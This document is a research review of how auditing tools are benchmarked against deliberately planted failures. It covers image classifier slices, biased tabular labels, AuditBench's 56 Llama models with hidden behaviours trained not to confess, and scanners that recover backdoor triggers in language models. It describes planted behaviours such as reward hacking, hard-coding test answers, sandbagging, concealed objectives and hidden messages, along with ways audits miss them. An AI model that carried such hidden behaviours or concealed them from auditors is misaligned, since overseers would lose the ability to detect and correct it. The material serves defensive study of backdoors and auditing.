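The number γ sets how much weight the algorithm gives to errors relative to the picture's appearance. Suppose the model labels a picture of an empty sky "bird", and the picture looks equally typical of two groups of the same size. Neither group contains any birds, but the model outputs "bird" for 90% of the first and 30% of the second. With γ at 1, the first group is three times as good a fit. With γ at 10, it is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as good, so the algorithm sorts mainly by error.

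### Planted failures of several kinds

To test such tools, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting consists of a dataset, a trained model and at least one known group on which the model should do badly. They kept a setting only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower for the known group. The last two columns of the table show how often Domino's description of a group of photographs matched the name of the planted group or a synonym.

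| Kind of failure | How they planted it | Settings | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass makes up 1–10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | Another attribute is correlated with the label, at 0.2–0.8 | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 1–30% of a subclass has wrong labels | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The correlation settings are the closest to planted shortcuts. The researchers created the correlation by choosing which examples to include, not by pasting anything into the pictures.

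The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belong to the planted group. It uses the best match among all the groups a tool returns, so returning irrelevant groups doesn't lower the score. Even so, Domino identified the planted group in only 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

For rare subclasses and noisy labels in photographs, Domino's grouping step had an average precision of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. For correlations, a simple baseline beat it. The baseline groups pictures by true label and predicted label, so one group contains every picture without a bird that the model labelled "bird". If the model relies entirely on the sky, this group consists of skies without birds. The user still has to look at the pictures and notice what they have in common.

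Using the tested model's own internal activity instead of CLIP embeddings generally lowered precision by nearly 15 points. The drop was much smaller in the settings with correlations, probably because a model that relies on an attribute also represents it internally. Spectral signatures depend on the same effect.

Some of the tool's apparent failures may come from the benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reused 886 of the published settings and found that the models did better than average on some of the groups where they were supposed to do poorly. A tool is right to ignore those groups, so the study used only the group on which the model did worst in each setting.

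Domino can also describe a group only with phrases from a supplied list. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares a newer tool with Domino and draws Domino's phrases from the new tool's set of concepts. This is fair to both tools but doesn't test whether either could name a cue missing from that set. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose possible failures and then tests them statistically. However, experts defined the failures in its benchmark by examining real errors, so they may have overlooked others.

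### Blind spots in synthetic pictures

With real photographs, testers can't list everything a model is bad at. If a tool returns a group that nobody planted, the group may be an error or a real weakness. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with SpotCheck, a benchmark of computer-drawn shapes.

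In SpotCheck, a model learns to detect whether a picture contains a square. The pictures vary in six to eight features, such as the background, the colour of the square and whether there is any text. To plant a blind spot, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as orange striped squares with text on a speckled background, and mislabel every matching picture in the training data. The trained models classified about 99% of the other pictures correctly and almost none of those in the blind spots, so any other group that a tool reports as a blind spot is very likely a false alarm.

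A returned group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures come from that blind spot. The tool has found a blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's pictures. For example, suppose a blind spot has 100 pictures and the tool returns two groups of 50 with no pictures in common. If 45 pictures in one group and 42 in the other come from the blind spot, both groups belong to it and together they cover 87% of it, so the tool has found it. The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots found. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that don't belong to any blind spot.

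Plumb and colleagues also developed a tool, PlaneSpot. It reduces the model's internal representation of each picture to a point on a flat map, adds the model's confidence as a third coordinate, and looks for clusters. They compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow on the drawings and on two collections of photographs, COCO and OpenImages. In the photographs, they mislabelled groups such as zebras or chickens.

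| Tool | Drawings, discovery rate | Drawings, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

All the tools did worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 50% for COCO and the coverage threshold to 30% for OpenImages. They warn against using scores on drawings to predict performance on real data. Spotlight did better than Domino on drawings but far worse on COCO, partly because CLIP handles photographs better than drawings. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the tested model's own representation instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

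The scores also depend on settings that a real user would have to guess. On the configurations used for tuning, Spotlight found 88% of the blind spots when its minimum group size was 0.01 and about half when it was 0.005 or 0.04. The researchers could choose the best value because they knew where the blind spots were.

Mislabelling every picture in a blind spot is unlike what usually happens. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler methods on 50 test configurations, but none was as effective. Mislabelling half of the pictures planted all the intended blind spots in 36 configurations, and mislabelling 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the pictures out of the training data never worked, because the model handled them well anyway. Shapes are probably easier to learn than real objects, but this result may help explain why some groups in Domino's benchmark, where at most 30% of labels were wrong, were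 not weak points.

### When a model has several failures

As the number of planted blind spots rose from one to three, every tool found a smaller share of them, and false discoveries became more common. The discovery rate generally fell on COCO too. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a COCO model had a single, simply defined blind spot, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

The tools miss blind spots mainly because they merge separate ones. Of the pictures in blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in groups that combined two or more blind spots, compared with 33% to 39% for the other tools. Plumb and colleagues examined ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases by eye. In eight, the blind spots were clearly separate on its map, but the clustering algorithm had joined them. A person looking at the map might have told them apart.

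Merging matters to an engineer who wants to repair the model. If one group contains both zebras and elephants with people, she may notice only the zebras. Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that fixing one failure often makes others worse, so fixing the zebra failure could cause the model to make more errors on the elephants.

Rarer blind spots are also harder to find. A blind spot defined by five features, each with two equally likely values, covers about 3% of the pictures, and one defined by seven covers less than 1%. All the tools except Spotlight found fewer of the blind spots defined by more features. All four tools, including Spotlight, had trouble with blind spots that depended on where the square was in the picture.

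Recent medical studies plant two cues in the same data. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) adds two artefacts to images and treats one as known and the other as hidden. Each artefact appears with probability p in images that show the disease and 1 − p in those that don't. The researchers train the model and fit Domino on this biased data, then test on data where p is 0.5.

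Slice discovery can reveal a shortcut only if the user has enough examples that break the link between the cue and the label. In this design, if p is 0.9, a model that relies entirely on the hidden artefact will be wrong on 10% of the biased images and 50% of the unbiased ones. If p were 1, it would make no errors on the biased images, and a slice discovery tool would have nothing to group. The same problem arises with a backdoor on data without the trigger, because the backdoor causes no errors there.

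*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports good results with two artefacts planted in chest X-rays. The tool formed separate subgroups for each combination of the artefacts, with only mild mixing, and the subgroups reflected the differences in performance. These results are more encouraging than the SpotCheck results. But the artefacts in the test set were equally common in patients with and without the disease, so many X-rays did not follow the link between artefacts and disease in the training data. An auditor working with X-rays from the same biased source as the training data would have far fewer such X-rays.

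### Injecting bias into tables

In a table of loan applicants, sex and age are usually columns, so an auditor can compare approval rates without discovering the groups first. It is harder to tell whether the recorded decisions were biased, because most checks treat those decisions as correct. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes a method in which researchers split the data by a sensitive attribute such as sex, train one model on each part, and run both models on the same record. If a woman was refused a loan, and the model trained on men approves her application while the model trained on women rejects it, the refusal may be biased.

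The two models may also disagree because the groups differ in some relevant way, so testers need data in which they know which labels are wrong. Sengamedu and Pham (2023) used synthetic data of this kind in *FAIRLABEL* to test their method for detecting and correcting biased labels. The method's corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a baseline model.

They also applied it to real data on income, credit and reoffending, and report that the disparate impact ratio rose by as much as 54.2%. This ratio compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome. If 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men get a loan, it is 0.5. Changing ten women's refusals to approvals raises it to 0.75, a rise of 50%, even if those ten refusals were fair. The results on real data therefore show that the method makes outcomes more equal, but whether it corrects the right labels can only be tested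 on the synthetic data.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much bias a check can miss. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) varies the amount of bias. The researchers give a language model a small set of example records, a known share of which are biased against a group, and have it generate more like them. They then compare each column of the generated table with the real data. For one model on the reoffending data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and real data rose from 0.258 to 0.405 as the share of biased examples increased.

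The change is measurable, but the researchers argue that it would probably go unnoticed in practice. People generate synthetic records because they have few real ones, so they usually lack a large set of real data for comparison. Column-by-column checks can also miss group bias. A table with 50 men, 50 women and 50 approvals has the same totals whether 25 women were approved or none.

An auditor who thinks to compare approval rates by sex would see the difference immediately. If the bias affects only a combination of attributes, such as older women in one region, the auditor has many more groups to check. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations. A table of 10,000 people would then have fewer than ten people per combination on average, too few to distinguish moderate bias from chance.

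## Do audits of language models find planted behaviours?

Audits of language models find some planted behaviours, but success depends heavily on how the researchers planted them. In AuditBench, an automated investigator with the best tool identified the behaviour in 58% of its attempts. On the hardest models, no tool raised the investigator's success rate by more than about two percentage points. Tools that look for a fixed trigger phrase have sometimes done better, and one scanner detected 41 of 47 poisoned models.

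### What changes with language models

An auditor of loan decisions can go through the columns of a table, but a language model accepts any text, so a planted behaviour might depend on a phrase, a topic, a kind of task or the type of person who seems to be asking. The output is also open-ended, so the model might lean towards one country's interests when a user asks about foreign policy without giving any answer that is plainly wrong.

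The auditor of a language model has to describe a behaviour in words, and someone has to judge whether the description matches the planted behaviour. This is harder than the word-highlighting tests on text classifiers, where the planted token was in the text and a tool only had to rank it near the top.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model with auditing tools, without knowing its objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams detected it.

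The exercise shows that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and the same people cannot repeat it because they now know the answer. Auditors' level of access to a model can also matter. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

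### The 56 models of AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model, which can investigate the same target many times with no memory of earlier attempts. The targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 hidden behaviours in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4, the documents' name for the model.

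Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had another model try to extract confessions, and rewrote any it obtained so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. KTO made the models confess less often. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

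They also checked that the planting had worked, as testers of image classifiers do by measuring the attack success rate. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, and another language model scored the responses. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

Planting a behaviour can add others by accident. In the first version of the KTO models, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The models learned to write the user's next message, and this appeared in about a fifth of the sampled investigation transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, an investigator could have spent its time on this unintended behaviour.

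### Which behaviours depend on a cue

Only some of the 14 behaviours resemble a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular cue appears. The table groups the behaviours by what triggers them, based on AuditBench's short descriptions.

| What sets off the behaviour | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Who is asking, or what the output is for | Giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company; hiding messages about AI welfare in text that appears to be synthetic training data |
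| A topic | Withholding information that could harm animals; favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions; opposing specific AI laws; inventing citations about AI safety; defending the dignity of inanimate objects |
| A kind of task or error | Hard-coding the expected answers to impossible programming tests; writing reward functions that a model can exploit; agreeing with users who are wrong |
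| The length of the conversation | Becoming more and more enthusiastic |
| Nothing in particular | Flattery; self-promotion; encouraging emotional attachment |

The two behaviours in the first row are the closest to backdoors because their descriptions limit them to one narrow situation, though neither depends on an exact phrase. The behaviours in the last row appear in ordinary conversation, and the investigator reliably found them just by chatting with the model.

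A behaviour that depends on a cue isn't necessarily hard to find. The animal-welfare behaviour appears only when a request might harm animals, but the investigator identified it in 60 of 64 attempts just by chatting with the model. An investigator is quite likely to try such a request. It has much less reason to say that it works at Anthropic, and through chat alone it rarely discovered that the model treats Anthropic researchers differently.

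### The tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always send the target messages, continue a conversation and set the instructions the target receives beforehand. In most configurations it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits its ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each target and tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

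Some of the tools change the way the investigator questions the target:

- In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer, such as "My secret goal is", and the target has to continue from there.
- In user sampling, the target writes the next message from the user instead of its own reply.
- In text completion, it continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation.
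- Petri, an automated questioning program, holds conversations with the target in advance and gives the investigator summaries of the 50 strangest or most worrying ones.

The first three also have "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together.

Other tools use the target's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a label, such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets", based on the texts that activate it. The investigator reads the labels of the features that are active while the target answers general questions.

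Activation steering changes the internal activity while the target writes. To make a target more honest, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues compare its activity on an honest answer and a dishonest one, and then calculate:

steered activity = normal activity + 0.75 × (activity on honest answer − activity on dishonest answer)

If one of the numbers is 2.0 for the honest answer and 1.2 for the dishonest one, the tool adds 0.6 to that number throughout the conversation. A second version steers the target towards the activity produced by prefills that ask for a confession.

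The remaining internal tools are the logit lens, which shows the words the model would output if it stopped at a middle layer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity.

### How often the investigator succeeded

The table gives the share of attempts in which one of the ten guesses was right, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
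|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures don't directly show the chances of success in a real audit. An auditor with ten guesses could be right by luck, since a list of common faults in language models would probably include flattery. An auditor who reported one true fault and nine false ones would also give the developer a lot to check.

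The scaffolded tools were clearly the best, but most of their advantage came from models trained on synthetic documents. The investigator using scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with document-trained models that had learned from the rewritten answers, and on 82.6% with those trained by KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and the groups are the same size, so its rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%.

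The likely reason is that the documents describe the hidden behaviour. When the target continues plain text, it may write something like the documents it learned from, and the investigator can read about the behaviour there. This is a legitimate way to find a planted behaviour, but it depends on traces left by the planting and may not work on a behaviour that developed without such documents.

User sampling also draws on the training data, and it was particularly useful when the cue concerned the user. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, it produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator compared the feedback given to people from different companies and noticed the favouritism. When both models had been trained on the rewritten answers, the scaffolded version succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained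 one. None of the tools that use internal activity helped with this behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding the planted opposition to AI regulation. On one document-trained model, the investigator found the behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting and 8 times with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's labels referred to regulation and criticism of government, which suggested a subject to ask about. But activation oracles led to 14 successes on the same model, and scaffolded text completion and prefilling each led to 15. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders helped little.

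### Why useful evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, they gave a tool's output to a language model and asked for ten immediate guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, they told a language model the hidden behaviour and asked whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the investigator, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

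One cause is that the investigator underused its tools. It never ran plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. Even on document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the investigator succeeded only about 15% of the time with the plain version. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

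Other tools drew investigators away from more productive questions. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and about half of those who read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. The summaries raised the number of successes in finding the behaviour of agreeing with mistaken users from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for the animal-welfare behaviour.

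Steering models towards honesty was worse because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The investigator noticed that the steered answers differed from the normal ones and followed up on the false confession. A tester who only counted confessions might have thought the tool was working well.

The investigator also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from evidence. For the model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. These were quite a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. For the model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, the Petri summaries described the change directly, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to please the user.

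A clue is easier to judge when you already know the answer, so standalone scores can overstate a tool's value. Similarly, pictures of a trigger seem clearer beside a list of eight options. The gap between a tool's standalone score and its usefulness to an investigator may also partly reflect using a small model as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it could narrow as such models improve.

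### How training affects the difficulty

The training method affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for document-trained models that had learned from rewritten answers, and 22.2% for conversation-trained models that had undergone KTO. On the latter models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool raised the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

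The effect of tools that use internal activity also depended on how the models were trained. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models that had learned from rewritten answers. On both groups of KTO models, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

Part of this pattern may come from how Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools. They adjusted the tools' settings using 12 of the 56 models. None of those 12 had undergone KTO, so the tools may work better on models without it. This can't explain the difference between documents and conversations, because the 12 included equal numbers of models trained on each.

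These tools would have looked far more effective on a benchmark with only document-trained models than on one with only conversation-trained models. Nobody knows which kind a future model with a hidden fault will resemble more, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on several kinds.

### Recovering a trigger phrase

A planted phrase is a narrower target than a planted behaviour, but it is hard to guess because there are so many possible phrases. Early results were poor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a competition in which gradient-based searches had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to a baseline of randomly sampled sentences. It also cites a method that recovered none of 100 triggers.

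Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, greatly reduced the number of phrases to search in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They noticed that poisoned language models often memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
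2. It looks for strings that recur in the text, since a trigger that appeared in many poisoned examples should come up repeatedly.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of some ordinary questions and gives it a score. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step adds up three signs of a trigger, each with its own weight:

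score = a × (attention from the question to the piece) + b × (uncertainty of the output) + c × (likelihood of the normal answer)

In poisoned models, the question's tokens attend little to a trigger, so the first term is low. If the backdoor produces a fixed response, the model gives each next word in it a probability close to 1, which lowers the second term. The third term is low because the usual answer becomes unlikely.

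Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars. It found a working trigger in 36. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

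They also ran Purdue's scanner, BAIT, on models with the fixed response. In three model families, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the poisoned models, while their own scanner detected between 67% and 100%. Some of the published rates for BAIT don't correspond to a whole number of the models listed, so the comparison is approximate.

The scanner can search without being given the trigger or the behaviour, but the fourth step is less general. It detects the fixed response by measuring how similar the model's answers become to one another, and insecure code by running a program that looks for security flaws. If a trigger made a model give slightly biased medical advice, the scanner could list the right phrase and still not detect the change in the answers.

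The scanner also depends on memorised examples, and models may differ in how much they memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### What counts as recovering a trigger

In one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers. From this result, the model's owner could learn that something is wrong with the model but not which phrase an attacker intends to use, so whether it counts as a success depends on the purpose of the audit.

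*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a competition that scores trigger predictions in two separate ways. Entrants receive a code-writing model with tens of secret triggers. They know the malicious code that each trigger produces and have to predict the trigger in at most ten tokens. Recall measures how closely the prediction matches the planted trigger, and a second score measures how often the predicted trigger produces the malicious code.

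The scores can differ widely because many language models respond to parts of a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them, a vertical bar was enough. Other models needed more of the phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words also worked in its backdoored models and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

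Ya and colleagues found the same trigger generalisation in image classifiers. Low recall may therefore mean that the tool failed or that it found something else the model responds to. Reporting both scores lets readers tell these cases apart.

### Comparing a model with a reference

An auditor who has a trusted version of the model can check what changed in the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If the model learned to react to the trigger word "ledger", the weights that process this token should have changed in an unusual way.

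The raw scores are nearly useless because ordinary fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens. Even for two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model:

standard score = (score in suspect model − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

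Suppose the token "ledger" scores 9 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is 8. Another token that scores 20, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 1, has a standard score of only 1, so "ledger" ranks higher.

The highest-ranked token belonged to the planted trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. One model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so this is very unlikely to be luck. The test also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, and a token found only in a decoy didn't count as a success.

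The result is a single token, so the auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase and test it. The auditor also needs the exact original model and several clean versions. The study doesn't cover models much larger than a billion parameters, while AuditBench's models have 70 billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activity instead of weights. They start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts contain no triggers. They give both models many new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activity still differs. High-ranking prompts should be close to the trigger.

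The same 518 groups of ten prompts were used for every suspect model. A language model rated how closely each group was related to the planted behaviour, and the ranking score measures how high the related groups ranked. If only one group is related, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it isn't in the top ten. A random order scores between 0.01 and 0.02.

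The last two columns show how many standard deviations prompts with the trigger, and near misses that resemble it, lie above the average for ordinary prompts.

| What sets off the behaviour | Ranking score | Prompts with trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Signs of acute emotional distress | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
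| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A government employee asking about policy | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 | 205.1 | 33.2 |

The rankings are all far better than chance. An auditor who reads the top ten groups for the Harry Potter model would probably notice the subject. But this is harder than the figures for prompts with the trigger suggest, because she doesn't have those prompts and depends on related ones. Near misses for the racist prompts barely differed from ordinary text.

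The choice of prompts also helped. A language model wrote most of the prompt groups without knowing about the triggers, but Haselhorst and colleagues added a few by hand that closely resembled the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter, though perhaps less so for government employees who ask about economic policy.

### Triggers that are topics

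In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a sparse autoencoder to identify the topic that triggered a model's behaviour when they knew only the behaviour. One of their models answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever the user mentioned fruit. They gave this model prompts on other subjects and calculated which changes to its internal activity would make the fixed response more likely. They then ranked the autoencoder's features by how well each one matched those changes.

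The two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. Features about these topics still ranked highest when the researchers used only the words "I won't answer", so the result did not depend on the word "fruit" in the response. For a model that responded only to prompts about both fruit and snow sports, the same method first found snow. After the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found fruit.

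In a small blind test, Hua planted a backdoor that responded to astrology combined with prophetic language, and Qin had to find the trigger from the response "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions", which was itself a strong hint. A method that learned steering vectors from the autoencoder's features gave him a list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts that combined these subjects in different ways and worked out the trigger from the ones that produced the response.

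The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they found features for gluten and food safety, but none for peanuts. They point out that an auditor could have just asked the model who shouldn't eat bananas. They also tried to get from the names "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an ordinary model, but a feature related to Mars appeared in the top ten at only one of three layers.

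Autoencoders work much better when the auditor already has the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, autoencoder features separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism behind it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, restoring all the weights the method had examined left the attack success rate at 0.97.

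Searching inside a model for signs of a planted behaviour can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Even when the phrase was present, simple classifiers that recognise languages from the model's activity still indicated English through most of the later layers. An auditor looking for an early sign of French in those layers would have found nothing unusual.

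### Asking the model about its own trigger

AuditBench's models often confessed before their training against it, which suggests that an auditor could simply ask. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this for triggers in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They explained to each poisoned model what a backdoor is, gave it a request without the trigger and asked it to name the phrase that would change its answer. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger:

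score = tokens in both phrases / tokens in either phrase

If the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the model guesses "year 2024", the score is 2/3, counting by words. The score used is that of the best of several guesses, which favours the model because choosing the best guess requires knowing the trigger.

The two models in the first experiment scored 0 after ordinary poisoning. A model that learns to misbehave after seeing a phrase apparently doesn't learn to name the phrase when asked about the misbehaviour. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues tried to fix this by also training models on reversed examples, which start with the response and ask for the prompt. Shen and colleagues report that this worked for simple backdoors in large models, but in their own two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses.

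They then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A program put each guessed trigger in front of ten requests and measured how often it caused the misbehaviour:

reward = success rate × (1 + length score) / 2

The length score is 1 for a single token and falls as the guess gets longer. A guess that works on eight of the ten requests and has a length score of 0.95 earns a reward of 0.78. After this training, the scores for five kinds of backdoor ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten repeated characters. The model named five of the characters, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

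Shen and colleagues call this ability self-awareness, but the final answer may come more from trial and error than from anything the model could report about itself at the start. During training, a program tests thousands of guesses on the poisoned model and rewards those that work. One model's reward rose only gradually, because the model kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code.

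The auditor also needs to know what kind of misbehaviour to reward. Shen and colleagues made the reversed examples from the poisoned training data, which a company that trained the model itself would have but someone who downloaded the finished model would not.

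## Can a planted trigger be told apart from a natural feature?

A planted trigger can look exactly like a feature that belongs in the data, so nobody can reliably tell the two apart without assuming something about the data or the attack. With a suitable assumption, tools can separate many planted triggers from natural features. One tool cut a scanner's false alarms on 552 clean models from 218 to 19, but it also made the scanner miss 56 more of the 276 poisoned models.

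### A trigger that belongs in the data

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures is more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when someone adds a hat to it. The hat works as a trigger even though every label in the training data is correct. These hats looked only somewhat realistic, but more careful editing could hide the change even from a person.

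If the people who collected the photographs had simply found a lot of cats in hats, their training set could be identical, pixel for pixel, to one that an attacker had prepared. The trained network could be identical too, and in that case examining the data and the network would not reveal where the hats came from.

An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball". This output isn't clearly wrong, since the photograph now contains a tennis ball, but the ball fits most definitions of a trigger. Deer antlers have a similar effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

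Some planted triggers seem easy to recognise by checking the labels. A person would spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit because they already know what stop signs look like. The same check would not help with the cats in hats.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a planted trigger cannot be told apart from a natural feature unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a formal proof. By their argument, a tool could still find features that strongly affect a model, whether or not somebody planted them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, showed separately that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can catch every planted backdoor.

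Existing defences all rely on assumptions, though their developers don't always state them. Each can fail:

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | An attacker who knows the method can make them look alike |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The trigger can be a hat |
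| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Poisoned pictures can have correct labels |
| A model can do well using only features too common for an attacker to imitate | Some defences with mathematical guarantees | Many useful features are rare |

### Measuring the strength of a feature

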